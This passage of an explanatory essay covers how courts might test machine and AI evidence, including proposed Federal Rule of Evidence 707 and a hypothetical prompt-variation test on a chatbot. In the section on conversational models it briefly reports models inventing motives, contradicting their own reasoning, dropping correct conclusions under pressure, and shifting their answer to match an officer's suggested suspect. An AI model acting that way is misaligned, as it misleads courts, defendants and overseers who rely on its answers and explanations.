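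Roth proposes safeguards for risky machine evidence rather than wholesale exclusion, partly because people adopted many of these machines to avoid the failings of human witnesses. She would have the software tested before anyone uses it in a case and give the opposing side access to it before trial. The opponent could then run the program with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. Where necessary, the opponent would also get the source code and the machine's earlier outputs, such as the stored data from a breath tester. Some machine evidence might also need corroboration.

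Welton (2024), in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, accepts much of this and asks which substitute suits which machine. In a 2019 assault trial in Pennsylvania, prosecutors relied on a report from ShotSpotter, a program that detects gunshots. An appeals court held that the defendant couldn't cross-examine the report's author because a computer had generated it automatically. Yet one Massachusetts police station had reported that the program worked less than half the time, and ShotSpotter employees routinely modified results when police asked.

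ShotSpotter uses machine learning, so its source code might have revealed little about why it classified a sound as a shot. Welton thinks its error rates would probably have been more useful to the defence. For PopStats, a DNA program, source code may have been what the defence needed. In 2015 the FBI discovered that the program had contained an error since 1999, affecting thousands of cases. Welton also considers testimony from operators and programmers, wider discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), and letting defendants test the machine on cases with known answers.

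Welton's reasons for confrontation include dignity as well as reliability. The dignity is that of the accused person, who gets to challenge the evidence against them, so this reason still applies when the witness is a machine, whether or not the machine has rights. It doesn't apply when an overseer questions a model about a deleted file and no person is accused.

### Proposed Rule 707

US federal rule-makers have tried to close one gap in these protections. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, including any AI the expert used, but the rule doesn't clearly apply when someone without expertise presents AI output. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program. The committee thought the hearsay rule probably wouldn't help, because its remedy is cross-examination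 and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined".

Proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony. The text quoted by Law360 exempted basic scientific instruments.

The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments, according to its agenda book (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). In the packet for the 15 January hearing, one witness objected that the rule borrowed "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" and left readers to translate it for machines (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The witness wanted the committee to write standards for machines directly. Roth was scheduled to speak at the second hearing, on 29 January, along with speakers from the American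 Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the American Association for Justice (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

Furman reports that most commenters found the rule's term "machine-generated evidence" too broad. In its written comment, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the term literally covers an ordinary computer printout. A few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the ACLU and others replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. Some commenters would never admit such evidence without an expert, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough.

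The committee then revised the draft to replace "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", require notice to the other side, and require an expert except in exceptional circumstances. Under a draft note, judges would consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether the opponent has access to it. These considerations are close to the safeguards that Roth and Welton propose. The opponent might also challenge a result by showing that the system had earlier produced inconsistent results.

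None of this is in force. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment and to consult technology experts first. In June its parent committee sent the proposal back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee met again in Boston on 15 October, but the account in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) is mostly about deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, so Rule 707 may never take effect.

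### Machines that answer questions

Another gap, according to the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, is that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use existing hearsay law to decide which of those statements to admit. Roth had argued in 2017 that the hearsay rule would be hard to adapt to machines because it centres on the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination.

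A lawyer can ask ChatGPT, unlike a breath tester, why it named the defendant. Taken literally, the committee's claim that nobody can cross-examine an AI process is therefore wrong for conversational models. But the model's answer may not describe how it reached its conclusion, since models sometimes invent motives or give answers that contradict their own reasoning. Pressing the model in court might also make it abandon a correct conclusion. If it kept its answer, jurors might find its fluent defence convincing whether or not it was right, as judges in consultancy often did.

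Questions are more useful here as an experiment on the model than as a request for an explanation. Suppose an officer gives a chatbot ten witness statements, adds a note that Smith is the main suspect, and asks who committed the crime. The chatbot names Smith. The defence gets access to the same model and runs the request 100 times with each of three versions of the note. Invented results might look like this:

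| Note added to the statements | Names Smith | Names Jones | Names someone else or nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith is the main suspect | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| No note | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Jones is the main suspect | 10 | 75 | 15 |

The chatbot's answer depends mostly on the officer's note, and the defence can show this without relying on the chatbot's account of its own reasoning. Roth compared this kind of access to putting hypothetical questions to an expert. If the answers had stayed the same under all three versions, the note would have had little influence, but the chatbot could still have been wrong every time. To find out how often it is wrong, the defence would need to test it on solved cases that weren't in its training data.

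Conversational models therefore strengthen the case for machine access and make that access easier to use, because a lawyer can vary the wording of a request without knowing how to program. They also carry a risk that breath testers don't, because the operator's opinion can change the result. The defence needs the whole conversation, including any hidden instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. Source code would probably reveal little, for the same reason as with ShotSpotter.

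The defence also needs access to the version of the model that named Smith. Companies update and withdraw their models, so the current version may not be the same one. An overseer inside the company can save the old version, but outsiders depend on the company for access. The researchers who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face couldn't question the main model involved, let alone run the same questions on a control.
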